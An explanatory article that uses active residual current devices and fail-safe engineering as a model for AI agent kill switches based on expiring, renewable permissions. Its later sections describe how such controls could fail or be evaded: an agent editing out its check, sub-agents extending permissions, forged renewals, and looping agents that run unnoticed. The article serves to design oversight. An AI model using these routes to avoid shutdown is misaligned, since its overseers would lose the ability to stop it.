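# Should AI agent kill switches default to off when control is lost? The active residual current device as a design model

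## What does a residual current device do when the power fails?

A residual current device (RCD) is a safety switch that cuts off an electrical circuit within a fraction of a second when current leaks out of it, for instance through the body of someone who has touched a live wire. Shops sell two types, active and passive, and both cut off the circuit when current leaks. In a power cut, an active RCD switches off and stays off until someone presses its reset button, while a passive RCD stays on, so the appliance starts again when the power comes back. The active type is a possible model for AI kill switches, the mechanisms people use to stop an AI system, because its designers had to decide in advance what happens when it loses the power that keeps it on.

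### How an RCD detects a leak

Mains electricity reaches an appliance along one wire, the line, and returns along another, the neutral. In a healthy circuit the two currents are equal. BEAMA's *The RCD Handbook* (2020), a guide from a British trade association, compares the circuit to central heating, where there must be a leak somewhere if less water returns to the boiler than left it. An RCD compares the outgoing and returning currents by passing both wires through a magnetic ring. Equal currents in opposite directions cancel each other's magnetic effect, but if the currents differ, the remaining effect induces a small current in a sensing coil on the ring, which trips the RCD. Tripping means switching from on to off, either because a fault appeared or because whatever was holding the switch on has stopped.

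The residual current is the difference between the line and neutral currents, and RCDs that protect people are usually rated at 30 milliamps (thousandths of an amp). According to BEAMA, a continuous current of about 40 milliamps can endanger the heart, and about 230 milliamps flows through someone who touches mains voltage and earth. The smallest ordinary plug fuse, rated at 3 amps, would not blow at that current. A 30 milliamp RCD doesn't prevent the shock but keeps it short, because it has to open within 300 milliseconds at its rated current and within 40 milliseconds at five times that.

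In practice, most 30 milliamp devices trip at 18 to 23 milliamps, according to the electrical wholesaler TLC Direct. Americans call the device a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) and set it lower, at about 5 milliamps. OSHA's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, a guidance page from the US workplace safety regulator, warns that the device does not protect a person who takes hold of both wires at once. All the current that goes out then comes back, so the device detects no difference.

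### What keeps the contacts closed

The two types differ in how they hold their contacts together. Ward (2005), in *Resettable switching device*, a US patent, describes a mechanism for each. In the electrically held version, two iron plungers sit in opposite ends of a wire coil, and springs push them apart. One plunger carries the moving contacts and the other carries the reset button. While the device is off but has power, a small current runs through the coil and magnetises the plungers, but the gap between them is too wide for the magnetic pull to close. From there:

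1. Someone presses the reset button. This pushes its plunger into the coil and narrows the gap until the two plungers snap together.
2. The person lets go. The stronger spring draws the joined plungers back, which brings the moving contacts down onto the fixed ones, and the appliance has power.
3. The coil current keeps the plungers together for as long as it stays above a threshold.
4. If the current falls below the threshold, the springs part the plungers and the contacts open.

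The coil current is a holding signal, meaning a current, message or permission that must keep arriving for the equipment to keep running. A spring keeps the device off without any signal or power supply.

The same mechanism keeps the device off when the power returns. The small coil current flows again, but it can only hold the device on, not close the wide gap. Ward (2011), in *Residual Current Device*, a later European patent, notes that holding a relay closed can take over 80 per cent less current than closing it. In the plunger design, a person supplies the extra force by pressing with a thumb.

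In Ward's proposed circuit, a leak opens the main contacts the same way a power cut does, by stopping the holding current. The leak detector does this by opening a second contact in the wire that feeds the coil.

For the passive version, Ward replaces one of the iron plungers with a permanent magnet. The magnet holds the contacts closed without any current, so they stay closed during a power cut. To open them when it detects a leak, the circuit has to send a current through the coil in the direction that weakens the magnet.

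### A hedge trimmer and a freezer

Greenbrook's *Active & Passive RCD Range* (2018), a manufacturer's brochure, recommends active RCDs for extension leads and outdoor equipment such as hedge trimmers, and passive ones for refrigerators and freezers.

Suppose a gardener is using a hedge trimmer plugged into an active RCD when the power fails. The blades stop, and at almost the same moment the coil in the plug loses its current and springs open the contacts. The gardener starts pulling twigs out of the blades without switching the trimmer off. When the power returns ten minutes later, a trimmer on an ordinary socket would start at once, with the gardener's hand between the blades, but this one stays off until someone presses reset on the plug. Restoring the power therefore requires a person to decide to do it, though the plug can't ensure that they check the blades first.

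A freezer owner, by contrast, wants the power to come back by itself after a cut. In a passive socket, a magnet holds the contacts closed during the cut, so the freezer restarts even if nobody is home. An active RCD would stay off until someone reset it, so a ten-minute cut could leave the freezer thawing for a week. *RCD06WPV Valiance RCD Twin White*, the datasheet for a passive twin socket, gives freezers as the ideal use for this reason. The passive socket still trips on a current leak and then stays off until someone resets it, so the owner risks spoiled food after a real fault but not after every power cut.

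Equipment that stays off after a power cut can do worse harm than spoiling food. OpenTextBC's *Low-Voltage Release vs. Low-Voltage Protection*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook on motor control, lists sump pumps and car-park ventilation among the loads that should restart by themselves, since a pump that stays off can let a building flood and a fan that stays off can endanger people. SLAC's *Machine Safeguarding Anti-restart Device Requirements* (2021), a safety rule at a US national laboratory, goes further. It forbids anti-restart devices on refrigerators, sump pumps and other equipment that has to run constantly, and requires full guarding of the moving parts instead. Which type of RCD is safer depends on whether an unexpected start or an unexpected stop would do more harm.

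Besides preventing unexpected starts, an RCD that opens when its supply fails can protect people from electric shock. Many RCDs detect leaks with an electronic amplifier that runs on mains power. If the neutral wire breaks between the street and the socket, the trimmer and the amplifier both stop because the current has no way back. But the line wire is still live all the way to the motor, and a person who touches it while standing on the ground completes the circuit. An RCD that stayed closed would be unable to detect this leak. According to TLC Direct, the British Standard for electronic RCDs therefore requires the device to open if its electronics lose the supply they need to respond to a leak.

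Purely electromechanical RCDs do not have this problem, because the leakage current supplies the energy that trips them. Ward writes that a lost neutral can disable electronic RCDs with a mechanical latch, though he also says that engineers generally consider the risk very low and that such devices are widely used. Electrical Installation Guide's *Description of RCDs* gives 50 volts as the minimum line voltage at which a voltage-dependent RCD can still trip. Some makers have dealt with the weakness. The *RCD06WPV Valiance RCD Twin White* datasheet, for example, lists continued protection with a lost neutral among the socket's features.

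### Latching, non-latching and latched off

The trade uses the word "latching" inconsistently. Ward calls the active mechanism "electrically latching", and Greenbrook uses nearly the same term for the active RCDs it sells. Schneider Electric's customer support page *Are the Exclusive white moulded RCD sockets Latching or Non Latching?* calls active sockets "non latching" and passive ones "latching". A buyer comparing these descriptions could reasonably conclude that they refer to different products.

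Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to the on state, not the off state. The RCD is "electrically latching" because a current holds its contacts closed, and "non-latching" because the contacts open without that current. Once they open, the spring keeps them open until someone presses reset. Control engineers call equipment "latched off" if it stays off until someone deliberately resets it, even after the cause of the trip has gone, so a "non-latching" RCD is latched off after a power cut.

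American catalogues use different terms. Hubbell's *Portable GFCI Line Cords* divides the company's products into "manual set" and "automatic set". Manual set matches the active RCD, and Hubbell recommends it for drills, saws, lathes and grinders. Automatic set is a third kind of device, which switches itself back on after a power failure but needs a manual reset after a current leak. Hubbell suggests it for pumps, portable lighting and engine heaters.

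| Type | Other names | Supply fails | Supply returns | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | electrically latching (Ward), non-latching (Schneider Electric), manual set (Hubbell) | Opens | Stays open until reset | Stays open until reset |
| Auto-reclosing | automatic set (Hubbell) | Opens | Closes by itself | Stays open until reset |
| Passive | mechanically latched (Greenbrook), latching (Schneider Electric) | Stays closed | Still closed, so the load restarts | Stays open until reset |

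### The no-volt release

Workshop machines had the same problem as the hedge trimmer, and the common solution also uses an electromagnet. In a magnetic motor starter, pressing the start button energises a coil that pulls the motor's contacts closed. The closed contacts then power the coil as well as the motor, so the machine keeps running after the operator releases the button. A power cut de-energises the coil and the contacts open, which also disconnects the coil from the supply. When the power returns, the motor stays off until someone presses start.

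Engineers call this a no-volt release. Metabo describes one in the manual for its HC 410 woodworking machine and adds that the switch will not engage without mains power, so nobody can set it to "on" during a power cut. OSHA (2005) confirmed in reply to an inquiry that US rules require protection against automatic restart on dangerous woodworking machines. RCDs can have this feature too, as OSHA notes that portable GFCIs include a no-voltage release, which disconnects the outlets if any supply wire breaks. The similar term "low-voltage release" has a different meaning in the OpenTextBC chapter, where it means that the load restarts by itself, and the term for a load that stays off is "low-voltage protection".

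A no-volt release works only if the coil draws on the same supply as the motor. SLAC explains that if the coil runs from a separately supplied control circuit and only the motor's circuit fails, the coil stays energised and the contacts stay closed. The motor stops for lack of power, then restarts as soon as power returns, even though the machine has a magnetic starter.

### Three separate properties

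An active RCD has three properties that other devices have only in part:

- It trips on loss of supply.
- It stays off when the supply returns.
- It needs a deliberate reset before it will switch on again.

In a power cut, the auto-reclosing RCD has only the first of these, and the passive RCD has none. Ward regards automatic reclosing as close to ideal for the user, because resetting an active RCD by hand after every cut is a nuisance. He explains that it is hard to build because the device must close again after a power cut but stay open after a leak, even if the mains supply then goes off and comes back. Otherwise a brief power cut would clear a trip caused by a real fault. CENELEC's *Portable residual current devices (PRCDs) without integral overcurrent protection* (2025), a draft European standard, adopts the text of a 2023 international standard whose new edition introduced a classification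 of portable RCDs by how they behave after opening on a supply failure.

A hedge trimmer's plug stays off when the power returns until someone deliberately resets it. Staying off does not guarantee a deliberate reset, however, if something other than a person can start the machine. A machine with a magnetic starter stays off when the power returns, but a computer program or a self-resetting level switch in a tank may then start it with nobody in the room. SLAC therefore does not accept a magnetic starter as sufficient protection on machines with a computerised automatic start or self-resetting instruments.

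Software raises the same issue more sharply. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. An AI kill switch is any mechanism that lets people stop an agent, whether by shutting down the computers it runs on, withdrawing its passwords and keys, or disconnecting it from the network. The simplest kind is a button that sends a stop command, and it fails if the command cannot get through. A kill switch modelled on the active RCD would instead let the agent run only while it kept receiving permission from the people in charge of it, and would stop the agent when the permission stopped arriving.

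The three properties may not all carry over to AI agents. Some agents do work that is safe to interrupt, like hedge trimming, but stopping others may cause damage, as stopping the sump pump can. Requiring a deliberate reset gives little protection if another program can perform it. An agent with code tools and working passwords might also be able to prevent its own shutdown, which a hedge trimmer cannot do.

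## Why do safety engineers make off the state that needs no energy?

The active RCD follows a rule that engineers also apply to trains, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Under this rule, called de-energise-to-trip, a loss of power or signal causes the shutdown. In the opposite design, energise-to-trip, the system shuts down only when it receives power or a command.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), India's edition of one part of the international standard IEC 61508, illustrates the rule with the brakes on a dangerous motor. Closing a pair of contacts releases the brakes, and opening the contacts applies them. A cut cable stops the current just as opening the contacts would, so the motor stops. If the brakes needed current to engage, the motor would keep running normally after the cable broke,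 and nobody would know the brakes didn't work until they tried to use them.

### Which faults people notice

Many safety devices sit idle for months or years, so a fault can stay hidden that long. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls a failure dangerous if it prevents the safety action and safe if it triggers the action when nothing required it. A failure is undetected if neither self-checks nor normal operation reveals it. Failures that are both dangerous and undetected matter most, because the protection is missing until the next test. Redesigning a relay to carry current normally makes a power loss a safe failure instead of a dangerous one.

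| Fault | De-energise-to-trip | Energise-to-trip |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire or dead battery | Equipment stops | Equipment runs on without protection |
| Burnt-out relay coil | Equipment stops | Equipment runs on without protection |
| Short-circuited relay contacts | Equipment runs on without protection | Equipment stops |

The last row shows that de-energise-to-trip does not remove every dangerous failure. It helps because relays break a connection by accident far more often than they make one. *Energise to trip?*, a slide presentation by the safety consultants Foord and Howard, attributes 80 per cent of relay failures to contacts that stay open, 10 per cent to the coil and 10 per cent to short-circuited contacts. If a relay fails once in a million hours on average, it fails dangerously once in ten million hours in a de-energise-to-trip circuit, and nine times as often in an energise-to-trip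 circuit.

Valves benefit less from an off state that needs no energy. In Foord and Howard's figures, 60 per cent of valve failures are "passing", which means that fluid leaks through the valve when it is shut. A spring can close such a valve, but it won't stop the leak.

The same reasoning applies to sensors. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, describes a heating system where the danger is overheating and the air-pressure signal rises with temperature. If the signal line fails, the controller reads a low temperature and adds heat, while the high-temperature alarm stays silent. An extra alarm for low signals would catch a sudden loss but not a slow leak, because the controller would keep adding heat to bring the reading back up. It is better to reverse the signal so that it falls as the temperature rises, because a failed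 line then reads as a high temperature.

### The railway air brake

George Westinghouse's first air brake, patented in 1869, was energise-to-trip. To stop the train, the driver sent compressed air from the locomotive through a pipe to a cylinder on each car, where a piston pressed the brakes against the wheels. If a hose burst or the cars separated, the air escaped and the brakes failed.

In 1872 Westinghouse patented a safer brake in which air pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and a valve connects the tank, the pipe and the brake cylinder. The difference in pressure between the pipe and the tank moves the valve:

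- When the pipe has the higher pressure, air flows from the pipe into the tank. The valve also opens the brake cylinder to the outside air, which releases the brakes.
- When the pipe pressure falls below the tank pressure, the valve shuts off the pipe and connects the tank to the cylinder. The stored air pushes the brakes on.

The driver now brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets air out, and if the train breaks in two, both halves stop. The pipe pressure is a holding signal for the whole train, although on a long freight train a drop in pressure can take up to two minutes to reach the last car.

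A spring holds the RCD's contacts open indefinitely, but the train's brakes stay on only while they have compressed air, which gradually leaks out. In July 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and left a locomotive running to maintain the air pressure. Firefighters shut down the engine after it caught fire. Over the next hour the air in the locomotives' brakes leaked away, and the handbrakes that the driver had set were too weak to hold the train alone. It rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

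Heavy lorries use springs to apply their parking and emergency brakes. Air pressure holds the springs back while the lorry drives, so if the lorry loses all its air, the springs apply the brakes and stop it from rolling away.

### Reactor control rods

A nuclear reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods contain materials such as boron or cadmium that absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods into the core stops the reaction.

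In a typical pressurised water reactor, latches operated by electromagnets grip the drive shafts of the control rods and hold the rods above the core. The electromagnets get their power through switches called trip breakers. If the breakers open or the power supply fails, the electromagnets lose their current, the latches let go and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. No motor has to start and no command has to reach the rods.

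The rods in a boiling water reactor enter from below, so gravity would pull them out of the core. Instead, tanks of water under gas pressure drive them upwards. Compressed air holds the valves on these tanks shut, and electrically powered pilot valves keep that air in place. If either the electricity or the air fails, springs open the valves and the water pushes the rods in. As with the train brake, the loss of a signal starts the shutdown and stored energy carries it out. In both types of reactor, the fuel keeps producing some heat after the chain reaction stops, so cooling has to continue.

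Process plants use the same principle on a smaller scale. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes the common arrangement: air pressure holds a valve in its normal position, and a spring moves it to its safe position when the pressure is lost.

### How to calculate the chance that a protection fails

IEC 61508 covers safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industry. Both use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection does not work when it is needed. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand recommend this measure for independent protections that are needed less than once a year, such as a system that stops a storage tank from overfilling when its ordinary controls fail.

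For a single channel, meaning one complete path from the sensor to the part that shuts the equipment down, the formula is approximately:

**PFD ≈ λT / 2**

Here λ (lambda) is the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and T is the number of hours between tests. The chance that the channel has failed is zero right after a successful test. It then rises almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test, so the average is half of λT.

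Suppose a channel has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶) and someone tests it once a year (T = 8,760 hours). The PFD is 0.00876 / 2, or about 0.0044, so the protection would fail about once in 228 demands. If a tank's ordinary controls failed once every ten years, the tank would overfill about once in 2,300 years. Monthly tests would reduce the PFD to about 0.0004, because a hidden fault would last two weeks on average instead of six months.

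The standards group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, SIL 1 requires a PFD below 0.1, SIL 2 below 0.01, SIL 3 below 0.001 and SIL 4 below 0.0001. The channel with yearly tests falls within SIL 2. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 because they have several layers of protection, while railway signalling requires SIL 4.

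The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. A smoke detector in the wrong part of a room may pass every test and still miss a fire. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* therefore adds one term for failures that tests cannot reveal and another for the time the protection is out of service for testing and repair.

### What an unreliable power supply adds

A de-energise-to-trip channel needs no term for its power supply, because losing the supply causes a shutdown. An energise-to-trip channel cannot act without power, so its PFD has to include the fraction of time that the supply is down, U:

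**PFD ≈ λT / 2 + U**

If the supply is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, U is 0.01. The total rises from 0.0044 to 0.0144, which moves the protection from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The supply accounts for about 70 per cent of that total, and even a perfect sensor, relay and valve could not bring it below 0.01. To keep the supply's contribution to a tenth of the channel's own PFD, supply outages would have to total less than four hours a year.

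The comparison favours energise-to-trip because it uses the same λ for both designs. *Energize to Trip (ETT) SIFs*, a discussion on an industrial supplier's forum, points out that a burnt-out coil causes a spurious trip in a de-energise-to-trip design but a dangerous undetected failure in an energise-to-trip one, so λ is usually higher for energise-to-trip. The comparison also treats power cuts and emergencies as unrelated, but a fire that burns through the supply cable can create the danger and disable the protection at the same time.

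Engineers still use energise-to-trip where the safe action itself takes power. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* gives the example of injecting a chemical to stop a runaway reaction. IEC 61511 requires such systems to have a backup supply and a way to detect lost power or a broken circuit. One detection method continuously sends a test current through the trip circuit, too weak to operate the device. If the current stops, an alarm alerts the staff. The current is a kind of holding signal, but its loss leads to a repair instead of a shutdown. Foord and Howard conclude that energise-to-trip can work, but that there are more ways to get it wrong.

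### Spurious trips and voting

De-energise-to-trip causes more spurious trips, which are shutdowns when nothing dangerous is happening, because a loose wire or brief power cut can stop the equipment. Lundteigen notes that these trips mainly reduce production, although stopping and restarting a large plant can also be risky. If an airbag inflates for no reason, the driver may lose control of the car.

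Adding a second channel makes the protection more reliable but can make spurious trips worse. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can shut the equipment down. The protection therefore fails only if both channels have dangerous faults at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, calculate how often this happens by treating the pair as a single item:

1. Either of the two channels can fail first, and the fault stays hidden for T/2 on average. One channel is therefore down for a fraction 2λ × T/2 = λT of the time.
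2. While it is down, the other channel fails at a rate of λ, so the pair fails at a rate of λT × λ = λ²T.
3. Once both have failed, the double fault lasts for T/3 on average before the next test finds it. The PFD is therefore λ²T × T/3, or (λT)²/3.

With the earlier numbers, this comes to about 0.000026, 171 times better than a single channel. But a false alarm in either channel now stops the equipment. If each channel gives a false alarm once every ten years, the pair causes a spurious trip every five years.

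A two-out-of-three arrangement shuts the equipment down only when at least two of its three channels signal a shutdown, so dangerous faults in any two channels disable the protection. There are three possible pairs, so the PFD is three times that of the one-out-of-two arrangement, or (λT)². This is about 0.000077, still 57 times lower than the PFD of a single channel.

Spurious trips almost disappear. The three channels together produce 0.3 false alarms a year, but a single false alarm only alerts the staff. If they repair the faulty channel within a day, the equipment stops only if one of the other two gives a false alarm during that day. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,800, so a spurious trip happens about once in 6,000 years. Course notes from NTNU, Lundteigen's university, call a false alarm in one channel a "spurious operation" and call it a "spurious trip" only if it activates the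 whole safety function.

### When all the channels fail together

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. Lundteigen gives the example of two shutdown valves that both fail to close because they have undersized actuators of the same type (the actuator is the part that moves the valve). Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Identical parts, a shared room, the same maintenance crew or the same software can let one mistake affect every channel.

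The simplest way to include such failures is to assume that a fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. Shared failures then add βλT/2 to the PFD. If β is 5 per cent for both dangerous failures and false alarms, the results change as follows:

| Arrangement | PFD, independent failures | PFD, 5% shared | Spurious trips, independent failures | Spurious trips, 5% shared |
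|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | One in 10 years | One in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | One in 5 years | One in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | One in about 6,000 years | One in about 190 years |

The one-out-of-two arrangement is now 18 times better than a single channel, down from 171 times. Shared failures account for most of the remaining PFD, and adding channels of the same kind cannot reduce it below about 0.0002. The choice of β therefore matters more than the choice between the two voting arrangements. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, bases its β values on operating experience with particular types of equipment.

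A shared power supply is also a common cause of failure, but its effect depends on the design. Three energise-to-trip channels on a supply that is down 1 per cent of the time have a PFD of at least 0.01, however their votes are combined. If the channels are de-energise-to-trip instead, they all trip when the supply fails. Voting cannot prevent this spurious trip, so even a de-energise-to-trip plant may need backup power.

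A common-cause failure defeated a de-energise-to-trip system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983. The protection system correctly removed the voltage from two trip breakers, either of which could have dropped the control rods by opening. Both stayed closed because the mechanisms that should have opened them on loss of voltage were poorly maintained and had stuck. About 30 seconds later, an operator tripped the reactor by hand. The manual control also sent current to a separate coil in each breaker, and this energise-to-trip mechanism opened them. The US nuclear regulator later had plants with similar breakers connect the second coil to the automatic system, so that an automatic trip no longer depended on one mechanism.

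### A signal that keeps arriving

De-energise-to-trip protects against the loss of a signal, but not against a false signal that keeps arriving, because a false signal keeps the equipment on just as a true one does.

Railway air brakes have had this problem. Each car has a tap at each end of its brake pipe so that workers can uncouple it without setting off the brakes. If someone couples the cars and forgets to reopen a tap, air is trapped behind it. When the driver lets air out at the front to brake, the pressure behind the closed tap does not fall, so the brakes there stay off. In one set of eleven accidents in New Zealand, eight happened because someone had left a tap closed.

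Electrical systems can produce false signals too. LANL warns that a short circuit between a sensor's power and signal wires could create a false high reading, though it considers this unlikely. Engineers find it harder to estimate how likely such faults are in computers. A relay can fail in only a few known ways, but LANL warns that some digital controllers fail unpredictably. A frozen program may leave its output switched on.

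For this reason, the 2000 edition of IEC 61508, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, does not rely on fail-safe design. It describes the concept as potentially useful for fairly simple systems with well-defined failures, but unsuitable for the full range of complex systems that the standard covers. A computer that issues an AI agent's permission to run is one of these complex systems, and a bug or an intruder could keep the permission coming after the people in charge had decided to stop the agent.

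## How can an AI agent's permission to run be made to expire?

An AI agent depends on several things at once, unlike a hedge trimmer, which stops when one pair of contacts opens and cuts its only power supply. A typical agent consists of a model, which chooses each action, and an ordinary program, which passes instructions to the model, carries out the chosen actions and returns the results. The two often run on different computers, sometimes owned by different companies. An expiring permission can control anything the model or the program depends on, but part of the agent's work may continue if only one of those things is cut off.

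### What is an agent's supply?

| Supply | What cutting it stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Every program on the computers that lose it | Jobs and sub-agents on other computers |
| Access to the model | New decisions | Scripts the agent has already started, or the whole agent if it can reach another model |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) | New logins to the accounts they open | Computation, and sometimes sessions that are already open |
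| Network | Contact with other computers | Work on the agent's own computer, and jobs it has already sent elsewhere |
| Tools | The kind of action each tool performs | Everything the agent can do with its other tools |

Cutting off computing power has the widest effect of the ways to stop an AI agent. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on how simple this is at one site: "You literally unplug a cable." It works only if people know where the system is running, and Vermeer considers it almost impossible on a global scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. The computers that run a popular model also serve many customers, so cutting their power to stop one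 agent would stop the other customers' agents too.

Credentials are more selective, because each agent can have its own. But agents can start other agents and pass credentials on to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would therefore make revocation apply to the whole chain, so that withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates its sub-agents' credentials.

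An agent's supplies can also change while it is working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments, without any change to its code. A cut-off that covers only the calendar would not stop the agent from spending money. The magnetic starter has the same weakness when its coil runs from a different supply than the motor. A run permission has to control the supplies the agent actually uses, and someone has to keep the list of those supplies up to date.

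### The expiring permission, step by step

The method needs a controller, which decides whether the agent may run, and a cut-off, which stands between the agent and its supplies.

1. The controller decides that the agent may run and sends the cut-off a permission. The permission names the agent, lists the supplies it may use and gives an expiry time. It also carries a digital signature that only the controller's secret key can produce.
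2. The cut-off checks the signature and stores the permission.
3. Each time the agent attempts an action, the cut-off compares the expiry time with its own clock. If time remains, it lets the action through.
4. Well before the expiry time, the cut-off asks for a new permission. If none arrives, it asks again at regular intervals.
5. The controller decides again whether the agent may continue. If so, it sends a permission with a later expiry time.
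6. Without a valid permission, the cut-off blocks every action. A missing, late or unreadable permission has the same effect as a refusal.

The people in charge stop the agent by not renewing its permission, so the method has no stop command. A broken cable or a crashed controller also stops the agent, just as a power cut opens an active RCD.

Software has no spring to open the contacts, so whether the agent stops when its cut-off fails depends on where the cut-off sits. If every action has to pass through the cut-off, a crash there blocks them all. If the cut-off is instead a monitor that runs beside the agent and shuts it down when its permission lapses, the agent can keep running without permission after the monitor crashes. This second design is energise-to-trip even though the permission expires, because the monitor has to be working to stop the agent.

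*WADJET* (2026) describes a hardware cut-off, a gate that every job must pass through. The gate is built on a small circuit board and sits between the ordinary software and an accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need. It decrypts and verifies each job, and accepts only those sealed with an authority's key.

How the switch treats missing information matters just as much. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) includes code for a simple switch. Before each step, the agent's program checks a flag and halts if the flag is "on". If the flag is missing, the code treats it as "off" and the agent keeps running. Hemingway recommends controls that block the agent when something goes wrong, but a fault that erased this flag would disable the switch. Changing one word in the code would make a missing flag halt the agent. Even then, the flag would have no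 expiry time, so an agent would keep running after everyone who could change the flag had lost contact with it.

### Why the check sits outside the agent

Hemingway stores the flag where the agent cannot write to it, so that a misbehaving agent can't switch itself back on. The check needs the same protection. If the check is a line in a program that the agent can edit, an agent with code tools can delete the line or start a copy of the program without it. The agent would then keep running even if the controller withheld every renewal. The cut-off should therefore run on a computer, or in an account, for which the agent has no credentials.

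A service can refuse an agent whose permission has expired. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stay valid only while the agent's parent, whoever or whatever started it, keeps proving that it is still active. The service checks a credential with a stored public key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. According to Deochake, common ways of revoking credentials require a connection to a central authority and can leave "zombie agents" running for minutes to hours after their operator has shut them down.

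If agents can give other agents permission to run, no permission should also outlast the one it came from. Without this rule, an agent with a 60-second permission from the controller could give a sub-agent a fresh 60 seconds just before its own expired. If the sub-agent did the same for a third agent, the third could run until almost 180 seconds after the controller's last renewal.

### Watchdogs and leases

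Engineers have long used watchdog timers to reset computers when programs freeze. A watchdog is a counter, usually separate from the main processor, that working software restarts at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and resets the computer.

However, an agent can do harm without freezing. Hemingway retells an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth in a loop. Every health check was normal, and no one noticed the problem until someone opened a bill for $47,000. A watchdog that those agents restarted themselves would never have run out. An agent's holding signal therefore has to come from the controller, which has to check something, such as the agent's spending, before each renewal. If the controller renewed without checking, the loop would have continued just as long. *Authorization Architectures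 for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists other reasons to withdraw authority, including a finished task, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of requests.

The expiry time comes from work on file caching. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how computers on a network can keep local copies of files without ever using an outdated one. A central server gives each computer a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds, and doesn't change the file during that time without the computer's approval. If the server can't reach the computer to get approval, it waits until the lease runs out. By then the computer has stopped relying on its old copy, so the server can change the file without hearing from it.

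Similarly, a controller can conclude that an unreachable agent has stopped once the controller has stopped renewing the agent's permission and the full term has passed, provided that the cut-off and its clock work.

Gray and Cheriton compare leases with the Andrew file system, whose later version in effect gave every computer a lease that never expired. The server sent a notice when a file changed. If the notice didn't arrive, the computer could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server, which it did every ten minutes. A stop button has the same weakness, because an agent that doesn't receive the stop signal can keep running. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, leases that expired after ten seconds produced only 4.5 per cent more server traffic than leases that never expired.

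The lease holder has to allow for delays and clock errors. Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable term as:

**usable term = granted term − time for the lease to arrive and be processed − allowance for clock error**

If a 60-second permission takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the clocks may disagree by 1 second, a cut-off that allows for both treats the permission as lasting 58.9 seconds. Without that allowance, a slow clock in the cut-off can let the agent run too long. A fast clock is less harmful because it only makes the permission expire early.

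A clock that stops is worse, because the permission never expires. An expiring permission depends on a running clock, unlike the spring in an RCD, which needs nothing to keep working. The designer can add a second, independent clock and block the agent when the two disagree. The designer can also limit the number of actions each permission allows. Hemingway's program has this kind of limit and stops after 50 steps, whatever the flag's value.

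Leases also depend on every machine sending truthful messages. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not false ones, so it doesn't protect against a forged renewal.

### How long can the agent keep running?

Suppose the controller issues 60-second permissions and the cut-off tries to renew them every 12 seconds. The cut-off's clock may be 1 second slow, and the agent's longest action takes 5 seconds. Right after a renewal, the people in charge decide to stop the agent.

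- After 60 seconds, the permission expires by the controller's clock.
- After 61 seconds, it expires by the cut-off's slow clock.
- After 66 seconds, an action that began just before the cut-off closed has finished.

The agent can therefore run for at most 66 seconds after its last renewal. The cut-off could reduce this to 61 seconds by stopping the action midway, but that might leave a file half written or a payment half made. Long actions can add more time than clock errors. If the agent's longest action took ten minutes and the cut-off let it finish, the agent could run for over ten minutes even with a one-second permission.

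Lost messages cause spurious trips. After each renewal, the cut-off tries to renew again at 12, 24, 36 and 48 seconds. An attempt at 60 seconds would be too late, so the agent trips only if all four fail. If 1 per cent of attempts fail, independently of each other, the chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The cut-off makes about 2.63 million attempts a year, and a run of four failures could begin at any of them. Each agent would therefore have about 0.026 spurious trips a year, or one every 38 years, and a company with 1,000 agents would have about 26 a year.

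A shorter permission stops the agent sooner but leaves less time to recover from a lost message:

| Permission | Renewal attempts | Longest run after last renewal | Spurious trips per agent per year | Controller outage that stops every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Every 2 minutes | 606 seconds | 0.0026 | Over 8 minutes |
| 60 seconds | Every 12 seconds | 66 seconds | 0.026 | Over 48 seconds |
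| 30 seconds | Every 6 seconds | 36 seconds | 0.053 | Over 24 seconds |
| 30 seconds | Every 12 seconds | 36 seconds | About 260 | Over 24 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Every 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 0.16 | Over 8 seconds |

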